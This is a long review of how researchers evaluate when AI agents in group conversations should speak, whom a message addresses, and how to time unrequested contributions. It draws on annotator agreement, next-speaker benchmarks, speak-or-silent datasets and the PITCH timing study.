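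The usual way to check such labels is to have several people label the same material and compute kappa, the measure that PARADISE applied to task success:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement annotators would reach if they assigned labels at their usual rates without looking at the turns. Krippendorff's alpha instead compares observed with expected disagreement. It is interpreted on the same scale and handles missing data better.

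Mori and her co-authors had three people label the addressee of each of 3,078 turns in the Teidan corpus, the Japanese recordings on which GPT-4o did badly. The label counts imply a chance agreement of about 25%, since "everyone" makes up 38% of all judgments and each person between 15% and 21%. The kappa of 0.52 therefore means that two annotators gave the same label to roughly 64% of turns. The annotators watched video and could use gaze, gestures and everything said up to that point.

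Agreement on the AMI meetings was similar. For three people who labelled the same meeting, pairwise alpha was 0.45, 0.46 and 0.56. It rose to between 0.58 and 0.67 on dialogue acts used to ask for something. Agreement was higher on the smaller set of meetings that Jovanovic and her co-authors labelled, with kappas of 0.70 and 0.81, but those meetings followed a scripted sequence of presentations and discussions. Content analysts often want at least 0.8 before they rely on hand-made labels.

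Neither coefficient, in its unweighted form, distinguishes small disagreements from large ones. If one annotator chooses "Omar" and another "everyone", they at least agree that Omar is being addressed, whereas "Omar" and "Kasia" do not overlap at all. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, suggest that weighted measures, which count some disagreements as worse than others, may suit many such tasks better, but that weighting makes the result even harder to interpret.

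Low agreement between annotators affects any system's score. On the one AMI meeting that all three annotators labelled, the new rules of op den Akker and Traum were right 61%, 75% or 60% of the time, depending on whose labels counted as correct. The highest score came from using the labels of the annotator who favoured "group". The 15-point spread is wider than the 11 points by which the rules beat always answering "group" across the whole corpus.

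### Degrees of address

Mori and her co-authors propose keeping the disagreement instead of resolving it by vote. In their model, every turn has an address level from 0 to 1 for each of the two listeners. The level represents how strongly the speaker is addressing that person. The two levels need not add up to 1, because a speaker can fully address both people at once.

Each label has an ideal point, the pair of levels it fits perfectly. "First listener" sits at (1, 0), "second listener" at (0, 1), "everyone" at (1, 1) and "none" at (0, 0). The further a turn's levels are from a label's ideal point, the less likely an annotator is to choose that label:

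probability of a label ∝ exp(annotator's bias − label weight × squared distance)

The bias measures an annotator's general preference for a label, and the weight determines how sharply the probability falls with distance. The program estimates all of these together from the labels.

In a turn with levels (0.9, 0.5), the speaker is clearly talking to the first listener and half talking to the second. The squared distance is 0.1² + 0.5² = 0.26 to both "first listener" and "everyone", and 0.9² + 0.5² = 1.06 to both "second listener" and "none". If every label has weight 4 and the annotators have no bias, the first two labels each score exp(−4 × 0.26) = 0.353 and the other two each score exp(−4 × 1.06) = 0.014. Dividing each score by the total of the four scores, 0.736, gives the middle row below.

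| Levels | "First listener" | "Second listener" | "Everyone" | "None" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.95, 0.05) | 95% | under 1% | 3% | 3% |
| (0.9, 0.5) | 48% | 2% | 48% | 2% |
| (0.9, 0.7) | 16% | 3% | 80% | 1% |

If each of three annotators has a 48% chance of choosing "first listener" and a 48% chance of choosing "everyone", each label has a 47% chance of winning a majority. Chance then determines whether the vote records the second listener as clearly addressed or clearly not addressed.

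Mori and her co-authors tested the levels by using them to predict what listeners did, and compared them with a yes-or-no label from the majority vote. Their fitted coefficients imply that a typical listener at level 0 spoke next about 32% of the time and one at level 1 about 58%. Listeners looked at the speaker for about 26% of the turn at level 0 and 52% at level 1, and produced backchannels about 36% more often at level 1. The levels predicted all three behaviours better than the yes-or-no label, by about five standard errors for gaze and three for the next speaker, but only just over two for backchannels.

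### Ambiguity or error

Mori and her co-authors take their result as a sign that address comes in degrees. In their example, from a conversation about a trip to Tokyo, C looks at B and asks what they were supposed to do there. B looks at A and asks whether there was anything they were supposed to do. A answers "Shopping" while looking at C. Two annotators labelled the answer as addressed to C, and the third chose "everyone". The disagreement seems reasonable, since A is answering both questions at once.

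The better predictions are weaker evidence than they seem. Even if every turn had exactly one correct label and the annotators sometimes made mistakes, a label that won by two votes to one would be wrong more often than a unanimous one, so a number that reflected the split would still give better predictions than the majority label alone. The researchers also left out the 134 turns with no majority label, which are the most likely to be ambiguous.

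*Exploiting 'Subjective' Annotations* (Reidsma and op den Akker, 2008) lists sources of disagreement other than slips and true ambiguity. A label scheme can force a choice that doesn't fit, and annotators can have different ideas of what they are labelling. The AMI labels show signs of the second problem. Some annotators treated an answer as addressed to whoever had asked the question, while others looked at whether the content concerned the whole group. Both approaches are consistent, but annotators who take different ones will disagree however careful they are. The Kyoto model gives each annotator a fixed bias for each label, so it cannot capture a habit that applies only to answers. Such a habit would show up as an in-between address level.

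Carelessness alone cannot explain the pattern of disagreement. Most AMI disagreements were over whether an utterance was addressed to one person or to the group. When two annotators agreed that a request was for one person, they always agreed on which person, whereas tired or inattentive annotators would sometimes have picked the wrong one. Agreement was also much lower when the speaker was looking at nobody, as happened in about a third of utterances. Mori and her co-authors did not ask the same annotators again some weeks later, which would show how much of the disagreement comes from slips, or ask the speakers whom they had meant, which would show how much comes from intentions an observer cannot see.

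Reidsma and op den Akker found that a classifier did about five points worse than its average on utterances during which the speaker looked at no one. They propose that it answer "cannot be determined" in those cases, so that it gives fewer but more reliable answers. Text chat has no gaze cue, so an agent would need some other sign that a message is unclear, and a test would have to accept "cannot be determined" as an answer.

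## Predicting the next speaker and deciding whether to speak

An agent that knows whom a message is for still has to decide whether to respond. Omar's question about the metro, for example, is open to the whole chat. Researchers test this decision with two tasks.

In next-speaker prediction, a system follows a conversation up to some point and predicts who will talk next. In the speak-or-silent decision, the system plays one participant and decides at each pause whether to talk. Both tasks usually take the correct answer from a recording. Ruth answered Omar's question with "found it, runs till one", so the correct prediction after his question is Ruth, and the correct decision for the agent is silence. A system that expected Kasia to speak next would get the prediction wrong, but if it were playing the agent, it would still be right to stay silent. Bhagtani and colleagues tested the decision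 because an agent controls only its own participation.

### Naming the next speaker in a meeting

Fukuda, Kano and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction*, compared trained classifiers, language models and people on recordings of AMI design meetings. For each utterance, each had to predict whom the speaker was addressing, whether the speaker would change, and who would talk next, knowing only what had happened so far. Next-speaker answers could list several people, because volunteers in a pilot study found it hard to commit to one. The researchers counted a list with only the current speaker as a prediction of "no change" and any other list as "change". They scored next-speaker answers only where the speaker did change, which was after about 64% of utterances.

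They scored the lists much as Jin and colleagues scored addressees. Strict accuracy requires an exact match, while F1 gives partial credit by combining recall (whether the next speaker is on the list) with precision (the share of listed names that are correct). If Ruth speaks next and the prediction was "Ruth or Kasia", strict accuracy gives no credit, recall gives full credit and precision gives half. People scored 47% on strict accuracy, 71% on recall and 52% on precision, for an F1 of 60%. In nearly a quarter of cases, people listed the right person but also listed someone else.

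| Material | System | Addressee (accuracy) | Turn change (accuracy) | Next speaker (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten meetings | Always the commonest answer, or a random speaker | 47.6% | 63.7% | 25.0% |
| Ten meetings | Support vector machine trained on the task | 56.4% | 66.5% | 40.1% |
| Ten meetings | Qwen3-14B, transcript only | 52.3% | 66.4% | 51.1% |
| Ten meetings | Gemini 2.5 Pro, transcript, sound and video | 55.7% | 68.3% | 47.7% |
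| Two meetings | Gemini 2.5 Pro, transcript, sound and video | 61.4% | 69.8% | 57.7% |
| Two meetings | Gemini 2.5 Pro, transcript only | 59.6% | 69.5% | 64.8% |
| Two meetings | People | 66.6% | 75.0% | 60.1% |

People judged only two of the ten meetings, 347 utterances in all, so their scores are comparable only with other scores for those two. On those meetings, language models reading the transcript predicted the next speaker better than people did but were worse at judging the addressee and the change of turn. Fukuda and colleagues note that Hilgert and Niehues had already found that text models predicted the next speaker better than people, but people in that study had only the text. In the newer study, people also had sound and video.

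The models' advantage probably comes from having a written record. People watched each five-minute stretch in order, pausing to answer after every utterance, and had to remember who had said what. The models received the preceding dialogue each time. Without it, Qwen3-14B's next-speaker score fell from 51% to 37%, and Gemini's fell from 58% to 26%, about chance level. Qwen's next-speaker predictions kept improving with more dialogue, up to about 40 utterances, but its turn-change predictions were best with only five. Whether someone is about to finish depends mostly on the last few remarks, while who takes over depends on who has been involved in the discussion.

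Gaze and tone of voice probably explain why people did better on the other two tasks. Gemini had the same video but seems to have got little from it, since its next-speaker score was higher without sound or video. When the researchers added text labels showing where the current speaker was looking, which human annotators had made from the video, Gemini's score rose from 58% to 63%, and Qwen's, on the full ten meetings, rose from 51% to 68%. Two smaller open models that accept video did worse than Qwen's text models, and one of them, Qwen3-Omni-30B, scored 14%. *Analysing Next Speaker Prediction in Multi-Party Conversation Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (Mori, Inoue and colleagues, 2026) also reports no clear overall benefit from visual input.

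The human scores may be too low because the twelve raters were not native speakers of English, though they used it at work. But each participant's headset microphone sometimes picked up someone else's voice, and in about 8.5% of utterances this gave some clue to who would speak next. That could have helped the raters and the version of Gemini that had sound, but not the models that read only the transcript, so it doesn't explain those models' lead.

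The 25% baseline also makes every system look a little better than it is. The researchers scored only utterances that were followed by a different speaker, so guessing at random among the other three people would be right a third of the time. The support vector machine's 40% is not far above that.

How predictable the next speaker is varies a lot within a meeting. Gemini and the human raters tended to do well in the same minutes. The raters predicted the next speaker less well in minutes when everybody spoke about equally often (a correlation of −0.39 between equal participation and their score) and, to a lesser extent, in minutes with frequent changes of speaker. They also agreed with each other less on the next speaker (alpha 0.48) than on the addressee (0.67).

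### Deciding for one participant at a time

Bhagtani and colleagues turned existing transcripts into 120,160 decision points. At the end of an utterance, they took a participant who was not speaking and asked whether that person should now start. The correct answer was "speak" if that person spoke next in the transcript and "silent" otherwise. The decision points came from company earnings calls (99,290, more than four fifths of the total), AMI meetings (11,900) and the television series *Friends* (8,970).

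The researchers sorted the points into four categories. The participant should speak when addressed directly, or when involved in the exchange and expected to reply without being asked. The participant should stay silent when a bystander to other people's exchange, or when what they call "referenced but not addressed".

With no training on the task, the best result was Gemini 3.1 Pro's balanced accuracy of 64.45% on the earnings calls. It reached 61% on both the meetings and *Friends*. GPT-5.2 scored between 55% and 59%, and the six open models between 43% and 56%. Repeating the instructions twice in the prompt changed the scores by three points at most, so the models had probably not just overlooked them. The breakdown for *Friends* shows what kinds of mistakes they made:

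| | Addressed directly (speak) | Reply expected (speak) | Bystander (silent) | "Referenced but not addressed" (silent) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 85% | 50% | 16% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 | 94% | 85% | 60% | 19% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 81% | 87% | 34% | 61% |
| Three people, average | 83% | 79% | 78% | 28% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after training | 100% | 63% | 87% | 69% | 73% |

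Most of the models spoke far too readily. On the earnings calls, Llama-3.1-8B kept quiet in only 21% of the cases where the participant was a bystander. In the meetings, Gemini spoke too rarely. It kept quiet in 89% of the bystander cases, but spoke in only 53% of the cases where somebody had addressed the participant directly.

Training on examples from the benchmark helped nearly every open model. The researchers report Mistral-7B's 23-point gain on the meetings as their largest improvement, but their results also show Qwen3-4B gaining almost 27 points on the earnings calls, where it had started below chance. A single model trained on all three sources averaged 72%. Only gpt-oss-20b hardly changed, which the researchers attribute to a conflict between its tendency to reason at length and the short answers it was being trained to give.

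In another variant, Gemini 2.5 Flash was given the correct answer to each training example and wrote a one-sentence reason for it, and Qwen2.5-7B was trained to produce a reason before deciding. Qwen2.5-7B's balanced accuracy on *Friends* rose from 67% to 68%, and its plain accuracy from 64% to 71%.

Some results got worse even as the averages improved. After training, Mistral-7B's balanced accuracy on the earnings calls rose from 49% to 58%, but the share of remarks addressed directly to its participant that it answered fell from 85% to 59%. Someone using it in a meeting would notice those missed replies more than any improvement in when it stays silent.

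### What counts as silence

The three people in the table scored 28% on "referenced but not addressed". That result would be hard to believe if the category contained only remarks like Kasia's about the bot, where the speaker talks to her friends about somebody else, because people know when others are talking about them.

In the researchers' example for this category, Chandler and Joey are looking through the videotapes in another man's apartment, and Joey is slow to understand what one of them is. Chandler says "Get there faster Joey!", and Joey gasps as he finally gets it. The label is "silent" because Chandler also has the next line. But Chandler addressed Joey by name, and Joey did respond, with a gasp that the transcript records only as a stage direction. Somebody who thought Joey should react would have scored zero for this case.

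It is hard to say how often this happens, but the "referenced but not addressed" category is suspiciously large. On *Friends* it holds 4,585 decision points, against 639 for bystanders. When Jin and colleagues sorted lines from English-language television by whom they mention, only 159 of 2,587 (6%) mentioned someone other than the addressee. They counted lines rather than decision points, but that can't plausibly explain the difference between 6% and half the data. The category seems to include many people who were involved in the exchange but didn't have the next line.

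The raters' overall score also depends on this category. They judged 100 cases from each category except bystanders, which had 60. If the four categories had appeared in the same proportions as in the full *Friends* data, the raters' balanced accuracy would have been about 57%, below Gemini's 61%, instead of 64%. The trained models beat people by a wide margin on this test, but perhaps only because they learned how the scriptwriters distribute lines.

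When one speaker produces two utterances in a row, the benchmark labels every other participant "silent", even if the first utterance was a question to one of them. In the ten meetings that Fukuda and colleagues used, the same person kept speaking after 36% of utterances. The benchmark also treats every utterance boundary as a pause, though in real meetings the next person has often already started speaking.

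Some of the models' bias toward speaking also comes from their instructions, which tell a model to speak if the last remark was a question to the group and the participant it is deciding for belongs to that group. After Omar's question about the metro, this instruction would have Ruth, Kasia and the agent all answer, and at least two of them would be wrong according to the transcript.

In a four-person meeting, at most one of the three listeners can speak next, so speech would be correct at no more than a third of a complete set of decision points. In the published data, speech is correct at just over half of the meeting points and exactly half of the earnings-call points, so the researchers must have left out many silences. This mix doesn't affect balanced accuracy, but it does affect how many interruptions people would have to put up with.

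### Conversations written with an agent in them

Meetings and television scripts do not include an agent, so *When2Speak* generates conversations that do. The researchers began with 16,000 questions and answers from Yahoo Answers. For each, one language model invented a social setting and chose the kind of help an agent might give, such as correcting a fact or drawing several views together. Another model then wrote a discussion of at least 20 exchanges among two to six people and an agent. After each human message, the agent either contributes something or outputs a symbol for silence. The resulting dataset has 216,799 examples, and in each one a model sees the last eight messages and decides whether to speak. In 86% of the examples where the agent speaks, nobody has called on it.

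The study reports the two kinds of mistake separately:

false interruption rate = interruptions ÷ all moments that call for silence

missed intervention rate = missed contributions ÷ all moments that call for speech

Balanced accuracy is 1 minus the mean of these two rates. Because about 87% of the test moments call for silence, the rates can be converted into the number of mistakes of each kind a group would see over 100 messages. The table shows these numbers for three versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Supervised training teaches the model to copy the labels, and reinforcement learning then rewards good decisions and penalises bad ones, with an extra penalty for interruptions.

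| Version | False interruption rate | Missed intervention rate | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy | Interruptions per 100 messages | Missed contributions per 100 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained on the task | 73% | 13% | 0.34 | 57% | 64 | 2 |
| After supervised training | 4% | 52% | 0.74 | 72% | 4 | 7 |
| After reinforcement learning | 23% | 19% | 0.67 | 79% | 20 | 2 |

The supervised model ranks first on macro-F1, the study's main measure, but the model that also had reinforcement learning does better on balanced accuracy. Reinforcement learning led to 16 more interruptions and four or five more useful contributions. Whether those contributions are worth the interruptions depends on the group and can't be determined from either average. The model trained with reinforcement learning also missed the target of a false interruption rate of at most 10%. The researchers suggest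 adjusting how confident the model must be before it speaks.

The same arithmetic applies to the fine-tuned models of Bhagtani and colleagues. At these proportions, an agent that was right 72% of the time, both when it should speak and when it should stay silent, would make about 9 useful contributions and 24 interruptions per 100 messages.

Among the untrained models, Qwen3-8B never spoke, while the smaller Qwen3-4B interrupted at 90% of the moments that called for silence. Supervised training worked worse when the model had to write its contribution instead of just signalling that it wanted to speak. Llama-3.1-8B missed 77% of the warranted contributions when it had to write them. A test that treats any written reply as the decision to speak may therefore underestimate how well a model can judge when to speak.

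The agent in these conversations has the right role, but the correct answers come from GPT-4-turbo, which wrote the discussions. Its prompt told it to have the agent appear one to three times, so the prompt set how often the agent should speak. A model that scores well has learned to reproduce when GPT-4-turbo would have the agent speak. The conversations had no human participants who could find those remarks useful or annoying.

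### Allowing more than one next speaker

When several people could reasonably speak next, one option is to ask about each person separately instead of asking for a single name. Jin and colleagues had a model play each participant except the current speaker, one at a time, and asked whether that person could plausibly speak next. They then compared how often the model answered yes for the actual next speaker with how often it did so for everyone else.

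| Model | Chinese dramas: actual next speaker | Chinese dramas: others | English-language series: actual next speaker | English-language series: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 80.6% | 70.4% | 95.4% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.2% | 55.8% | 66.0% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.8% | 40.8% | 26.5% | 24.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.6% | 79.2% | 99.7% | 99.5% |

On the English lines, gpt-oss-120b answered yes for practically everyone, so it didn't distinguish speakers from non-speakers. Llama barely distinguished them either, though it mostly answered no. The other results are harder to interpret. GPT-5 mini answered yes for 70% of the people who stayed silent in the Chinese scripts. Some of those answers must be mistakes, but others are correct, since a character who didn't speak may still have had good reason to. The data doesn't show which are which, so although the score for "others"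 should be low but not zero, its correct value is unknown.

Differences between two runs of one model are easier to interpret. When the prompt also stated the characters' relationships, GPT-5 mini accepted the actual next speaker more often in the Chinese dramas (85%) and other people less often (66%). Qwen accepted both more often, which could simply mean it had become more permissive.

MPCEVAL, by Zhang and colleagues, scores a predicted next speaker on whether the conversation so far justifies the choice, for example because someone has just named that person or because that person spoke recently. It doesn't check the prediction against who spoke next in the recording, so Ruth and Kasia could both be good predictions after the same message. Recent participation is a doubtful criterion for an agent, though, because one that has rightly kept quiet for twenty messages would score zero on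 it, even if it is the only participant that can tell the group when the last metro leaves.

Mori and colleagues found that multimodal models also tend to settle on a single participant even when the conversation doesn't determine who speaks next. Stating the rules of turn-taking in the prompt reduced this bias. An agent with the same bias might assume that it must answer a question put to the whole group, or that someone else must.

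### Whether an agent should do what a person did

All the tests on recordings assume that an agent should do what the participant in its place did. This is the single-reference problem again, and it partly explains the trouble with silence labels. If Ruth had been on a train with no signal when Omar asked about the metro, the agent would have answered, everyone would have been satisfied, and the correct label for the same message would have been "speak". As Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Should AI Chime In?*, a transcript also doesn't show when people would have welcomed information that never came up.

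A deeper objection is that the agent isn't one of the people. Bhagtani and colleagues let the model learn any participant's behaviour, then put the agent in that participant's position. Omar tells the group when he lands because it is his flight. Kasia objects to an expensive flat because she will be paying for it. A marketing expert in an AMI meeting talks about sales because the others expect it of that role. An agent has no flight, no budget and usually no vote, and it may have been invited to do only one thing, such as find places to stay. If it learned to talk as often as an average participant, it would take about a quarter of the turns in a group of four, which is more than most people would want.

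This objection is much weaker when the agent stands in for a particular person. What that person did is then a sensible target, since the agent's job is to say what they would have said. *Speak for Me* (Khan, Kirstein and colleagues, 2026) tested delegates, agents that attend a meeting in place of an absent participant. It used the first 60% of each AMI meeting to build a profile of the participant being represented. The test cases were 1,126 points that these participants had made in the rest of the meetings. For each point, the delegate followed the meeting from a cue shortly before it and had five turns in which to make it. The scoring recorded whether and when the delegate spoke, and whether it made the same point without inventing or repeating anything.

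GPT-4o, given the transcript and the person's profile, said nothing in 51% of these episodes. Most models showed the opposite bias in the other tests, so how much a model talks evidently depends on its role and instructions as well as the model itself. The researchers then built a system that keeps a running record of the topic, open questions, each person's position, what people have already covered and who has the floor. With this record, the delegate stayed silent in only 2.5% of episodes and made the right point on time in 52%, up from 26%. But attempts that earned no credit also rose, from 23% to 45%.

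Even this design has some of the single-reference problem. The delegate gets no credit for making a different point that the person's briefing supports, though the absent person might have been glad to hear it made. Each episode is also built around something the person did say, so there are no long stretches in which the person had nothing to add. A delegate that talked constantly would therefore also have a low silence rate. The share of off-topic contributions did go up by about five points with the new system.

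The kind of talk in the recordings also matters. Television writers give each line a purpose, rarely let characters talk over one another, and decide who speaks next for the sake of the plot or a joke. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that scripts may not capture the overlaps and hesitations of family or workplace conversation. In an earnings call, a moderator usually introduces the speakers, and presentations and questions follow a set order. Even the AMI meetings used in these tests are role-play, although the participants chose their own words. Results from any of these sources are weak evidence about a group chat among four friends, who can write at the same time and answer an hour late.

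### What recordings are still good for

The main argument for using recorded behaviour is that every listener supplies a label at the end of every utterance, and nobody has to be paid for it. This let Bhagtani and her co-authors assemble 120,160 decision points, while their human raters judged only 360. Wang and colleagues needed 89 people in 90-minute sessions to collect 1,091 judgments about timing from the participants themselves, far fewer than training a model requires.

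Imperfect labels can also still separate good agents from bad ones. Suppose that a fifth of the labels are wrong, at random, and that speech and silence are equally common. An agent's measured balanced accuracy would then be

measured score = 50% + (1 − 2 × 0.2) × (true score − 50%)

so an agent that was really right 90% of the time would score 74%, and one that was right 60% of the time would score 56%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 18, but the better agent stays ahead. Random mistakes in the labels therefore can't explain a result like that of Llama-3.1-8B, which kept quiet at one in five of the earnings-call moments when it was a bystander.

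The mistakes in these labels are systematic, however. They mostly affect people who were taking part and may well have been addressed, and they always mark speaking as wrong. A model trained on these labels learns to stay silent in those situations. This may partly explain why Mistral-7B stopped answering so many direct remarks, though other explanations are possible, such as the equal weight that training gave to all four categories.

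Results are more trustworthy in the two extreme categories, where somebody calls on a participant directly or the participant has no part in the exchange. The human raters agreed with the *Friends* transcript about 80% of the time in these cases, so a model that does much worse has a real fault, whichever way it errs. For cases in the middle, a difference of three or four points between two models means very little, since the raters themselves ranged from 60% to 66% and agreed with one another only moderately (average kappa 0.49).

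Newer models have not had the same test. The strongest models Bhagtani and her co-authors tested were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Fukuda and colleagues' strongest was Gemini 2.5 Pro, all several releases behind the best of late 2026. The nearest evidence is from Wang and colleagues, who tested how well models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash, chose when to make a contribution that someone had already written. When the models had to decide as the conversation unfolded, nearly half of the contributions across all models came too early.

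## Choosing the moment for an unrequested contribution

An agent can make a useful contribution at a bad moment. Suppose the agent in the Porto chat knows that the city charges visitors a nightly tax. The tax is relevant as soon as the friends start talking about where to sleep, but mentioning it would distract them while Kasia is still fetching her links and irritate them after someone has paid for a flat. The best moment is probably when they are comparing prices.

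A message is relevant if it fits what the group is talking about, and well timed if now is a better moment for it than later. The speak-or-silent tests built from transcripts can't separate relevance from timing, because each decision point covers only whether to speak at that moment, with no comparison to later ones.

### Weighing help against interruption

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, set out in 1999 how a program could weigh the value of helping against the cost of interrupting. His example was LookOut, which read the email a user had open and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It then opened the calendar, asked first, or did nothing. Opening the calendar is the better choice than doing nothing when that probability is above

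threshold = cost of unwanted help ÷ (cost of unwanted help + benefit of wanted help)

Unrequested help is worth offering when the probability that the user wants it is above a threshold. The threshold depends on the harm done by unwanted help and the benefit of wanted help, both compared with offering no help. If the benefit is three times the harm, the threshold is 25%. Unwanted help does more harm when the user is absorbed in something else, so the threshold is higher then.

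Horvitz had a single user in mind. In the Porto chat, the tax message might help only Kasia, while an unwanted message would bother all three friends. With the same values per person as before, the harm from an unwanted message triples and the threshold rises to 50%.

The rule compares acting with doing nothing, but an agent in a group often has to choose between speaking now and speaking five messages later. Horvitz dealt with delay separately. He found that people took longer to open the calendar after a long email, so LookOut held back its offer until they had probably finished reading. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013) includes delay in the calculation itself. An alert about a new email is worth sending now if finding the email later, unprompted, would harm the user more than the interruption does.

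Delaying the tax message does almost no harm until somebody is about to pay a deposit, and then it does a lot. *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), a survey, describes a policy called bounded deferral, in which the program holds a message while the user is busy, but only up to a maximum time the user has set. Nobody sets such a limit in a group chat, so the agent has to guess when the topic will close.

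Some recent group agents make the two judgments separately. *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (Schumann, Bader and colleagues, 2026) describes one that scores how urgently the group needs a piece of information, then weighs that score against how much conversation has passed since the agent last spoke. This stops the agent from talking too often, but it doesn't help the agent judge whether a better moment is coming.

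### Asking the people who took part

In October 2026 Wang and colleagues published PITCH (Proactive Intervention Timing in Chat), a benchmark that isolates timing by fixing the message in advance. They collected the data in four phases:

1. Groups of two to four people held an unscripted typed conversation for 15 to 25 minutes. Some discussed a research topic and others planned a trip or an event.
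2. The participants reread the conversation and wrote factual messages that could have helped, such as a price or a piece of evidence. They could use a search tool and an AI drafting tool.
3. Each member judged each message alone. They either chose an ideal turn and an acceptable window, running from the turn at which the message becomes relevant to the last turn at which it is still useful, or marked the message "do not surface", meaning that it should not appear at all.
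4. The members saw one another's choices and could revise their own. They did not have to agree.

A language model also removed phrases such as "as you mentioned earlier" from the messages, because they would have revealed where each message belonged.

The 89 participants held 35 conversations (21 about research and 14 about plans) with a total of 2,194 turns, and wrote 384 messages. The people who wrote the messages made 384 of the 1,091 judgments, and other group members made the remaining 707.

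Participants agreed on a rough period far more often than on an exact turn. Everyone's windows overlapped for 296 messages (77%), but everyone chose the same ideal turn for only 114 (30%). A typical window was six or seven turns wide, and the typical overlap was three turns. For about a tenth of the messages, the earliest and latest ideal turns were at least 19 turns apart. Some messages have two good moments. For example, participants placed a snack suggestion both where food first came up and where the topic returned much later.

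Seeing the others' choices increased agreement. A participant's ideal turn matched that of 31% of the other members before this phase and 41% after it. People kept their original ideal turn in 85% of the preferences they revisited, so most opinions were fairly firm, but some of the agreement in the final data may come from people deferring to one another.

### Scoring a placement

Suppose Kasia posts her links at turn 10 and the friends later judge the timing of the tax message. Ruth would accept it after any turn from 10 to 16, ideally 12; Omar from 12 to 20, ideally 15; and Kasia from 14 to 18, ideally 16. One of several measures Wang and colleagues use to compare a placement with these preferences is drift, the distance in turns to the nearest ideal turn, which is negative if the agent spoke early.

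| Agent speaks after turn | Someone's ideal turn | In someone's window | In everyone's window | Drift | People whose window includes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | no | no | no | −4 | 0 of 3 |
| 12 | yes | yes | no | 0 | 2 of 3 |
| 14 | no | yes | yes | −1 | 3 of 3 |
| 15 | yes | yes | yes | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| 19 | no | yes | no | +3 | 1 of 3 |

Turn 8, when Kasia has only just said that she is looking for flats, fails every measure, although a message about the cost of staying in Porto would already be relevant. Turn 14 is acceptable to everyone but fails the study's main measure because it is nobody's ideal turn. Turn 12 passes that measure even though Kasia would find it too early. For an agent whose messages everyone has to read, the everyone's-window column seems the better guide, but Wang and colleagues can compute it only for the 296 messages whose windows overlap. The measures based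 on "someone" also become easier to pass as a group grows, because each extra person adds another ideal turn to hit.

### With hindsight and without it

Wang and colleagues tested 15 models, most of them both with and without extended reasoning, which made 28 configurations. They used three conditions:

- Turn by turn: the model sees the conversation up to the current turn and decides whether to insert the message now. Its first "yes" is final.
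- Five-turn lookahead: the model decides with the next five turns in view and can insert the message a few turns back, as some threaded chats would allow.
- Whole transcript: the model reads the finished conversation and picks one turn.

The table gives averages over all configurations. The bottom rows show results for people who did the task turn by turn without having taken part in the conversations, and for picking a turn at random.

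| | Someone's ideal turn | In someone's window | In everyone's window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, whole transcript | 57.8% | 92.7% | 73.3% |
| Models, five-turn lookahead | 22.4% | 52.2% | 27.8% |
| Models, turn by turn | 19.0% | 50.5% | 24.2% |
| Lay people, turn by turn | 23.7% | 53.7% | 33.2% |
| Random turn | 3.7% | 25.5% | 7.6% |

When models were given the whole transcript, they placed contributions about as well as the participants did. On average, a model's placement fell inside the windows of 77% of the group, while a participant's placement fell inside those of 76% of the other members. When models worked turn by turn, their figure dropped to 35%.

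Nearly all the errors in the turn-by-turn condition came from speaking too early. Models spoke before anyone's window had opened in 46.4% of cases and after every window had closed in only 1.0%. On average they spoke 27% of the way through a conversation, while participants placed the same messages about halfway through.

Agents speak too early partly because a live agent must decide after every turn whether to speak, and one mistaken "yes" settles the result. Suppose the first acceptable moment is 20 turns away and the agent has a 5% chance of wrongly speaking at each turn before it. The chance of making no mistake is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the agent will speak too early 64% of the time. The same agent would look excellent in a speak-or-silent test, because it correctly stays silent at 95% of such moments. To speak too early in no more than a tenth of cases, it would need an error rate of about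 0.5% per turn.

But accumulated mistakes can't be the whole explanation. In *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 20 annotators judged 8,000 responses from agents that watched one person's email, calendar and messages and could offer help unasked. Each response came from a separate checkpoint, so mistakes could not build up, yet help still came too early almost three times as often as too late. That ratio depends partly on how many checkpoints fell before the useful period, but the pattern extends to newer models than those in PITCH. Claude Opus 5.5 was too early in 10.9% of its responses and too late in 3.9%.

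The lay people in PITCH were also early, in 39.7% of cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that they did better than the models, but the evidence for this is thin. The paper gives the number of lay placements as 192 in one place and 331 in another, and even with 331, the margin of error on the lay people's 23.7% is about five points, roughly the size of the gap. The lay people could also earn a bonus for landing inside a window. The researchers excluded people who picked the first available turns whatever the conversation was about, which would have reduced early placements, but they applied no such filter to the models. The best configuration, Gemini 3.6 Flash with reasoning, matched someone's ideal turn 32.8% of the time, well above the lay people. The worst, gpt-oss-120b with reasoning, did so 6.2% of the time.

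Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek V4 Pro classify the reasoning behind 4,349 decisions to speak in the turn-by-turn condition. In 92.8% of them, the reasoning was only that the message fitted the current point in the conversation. In 7.0%, it was that this was the right moment to speak. In 0.14%, about six cases, the reasoning included the option of waiting.

These figures fit the early placements well, but they are weaker evidence against the models than they seem. The researchers classified only decisions to speak, so the sample leaves out cases where a model considered waiting and then did wait. The task instruction also asked only whether to insert the message now. A prompt that mentioned that a better moment might come later could produce different reasoning, and perhaps better timing. Wang and colleagues leave that test to future work.

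### What the preferences can show

The participants chose their ideal turns after reading the whole conversation, including how it ended. Part of the gap between 57.8% and 19.0% therefore comes from information about later turns, which a live agent never has. Seeing five future turns added only 3.4 points.

The preferences are still a sensible target because they come from the people who would have received the message. But they don't show whether a message would have improved the discussion, or how people would have felt about getting it while they were typing a reply. How the message would have changed the rest of the conversation can't be learned from a fixed recording and has to be tested with live groups.

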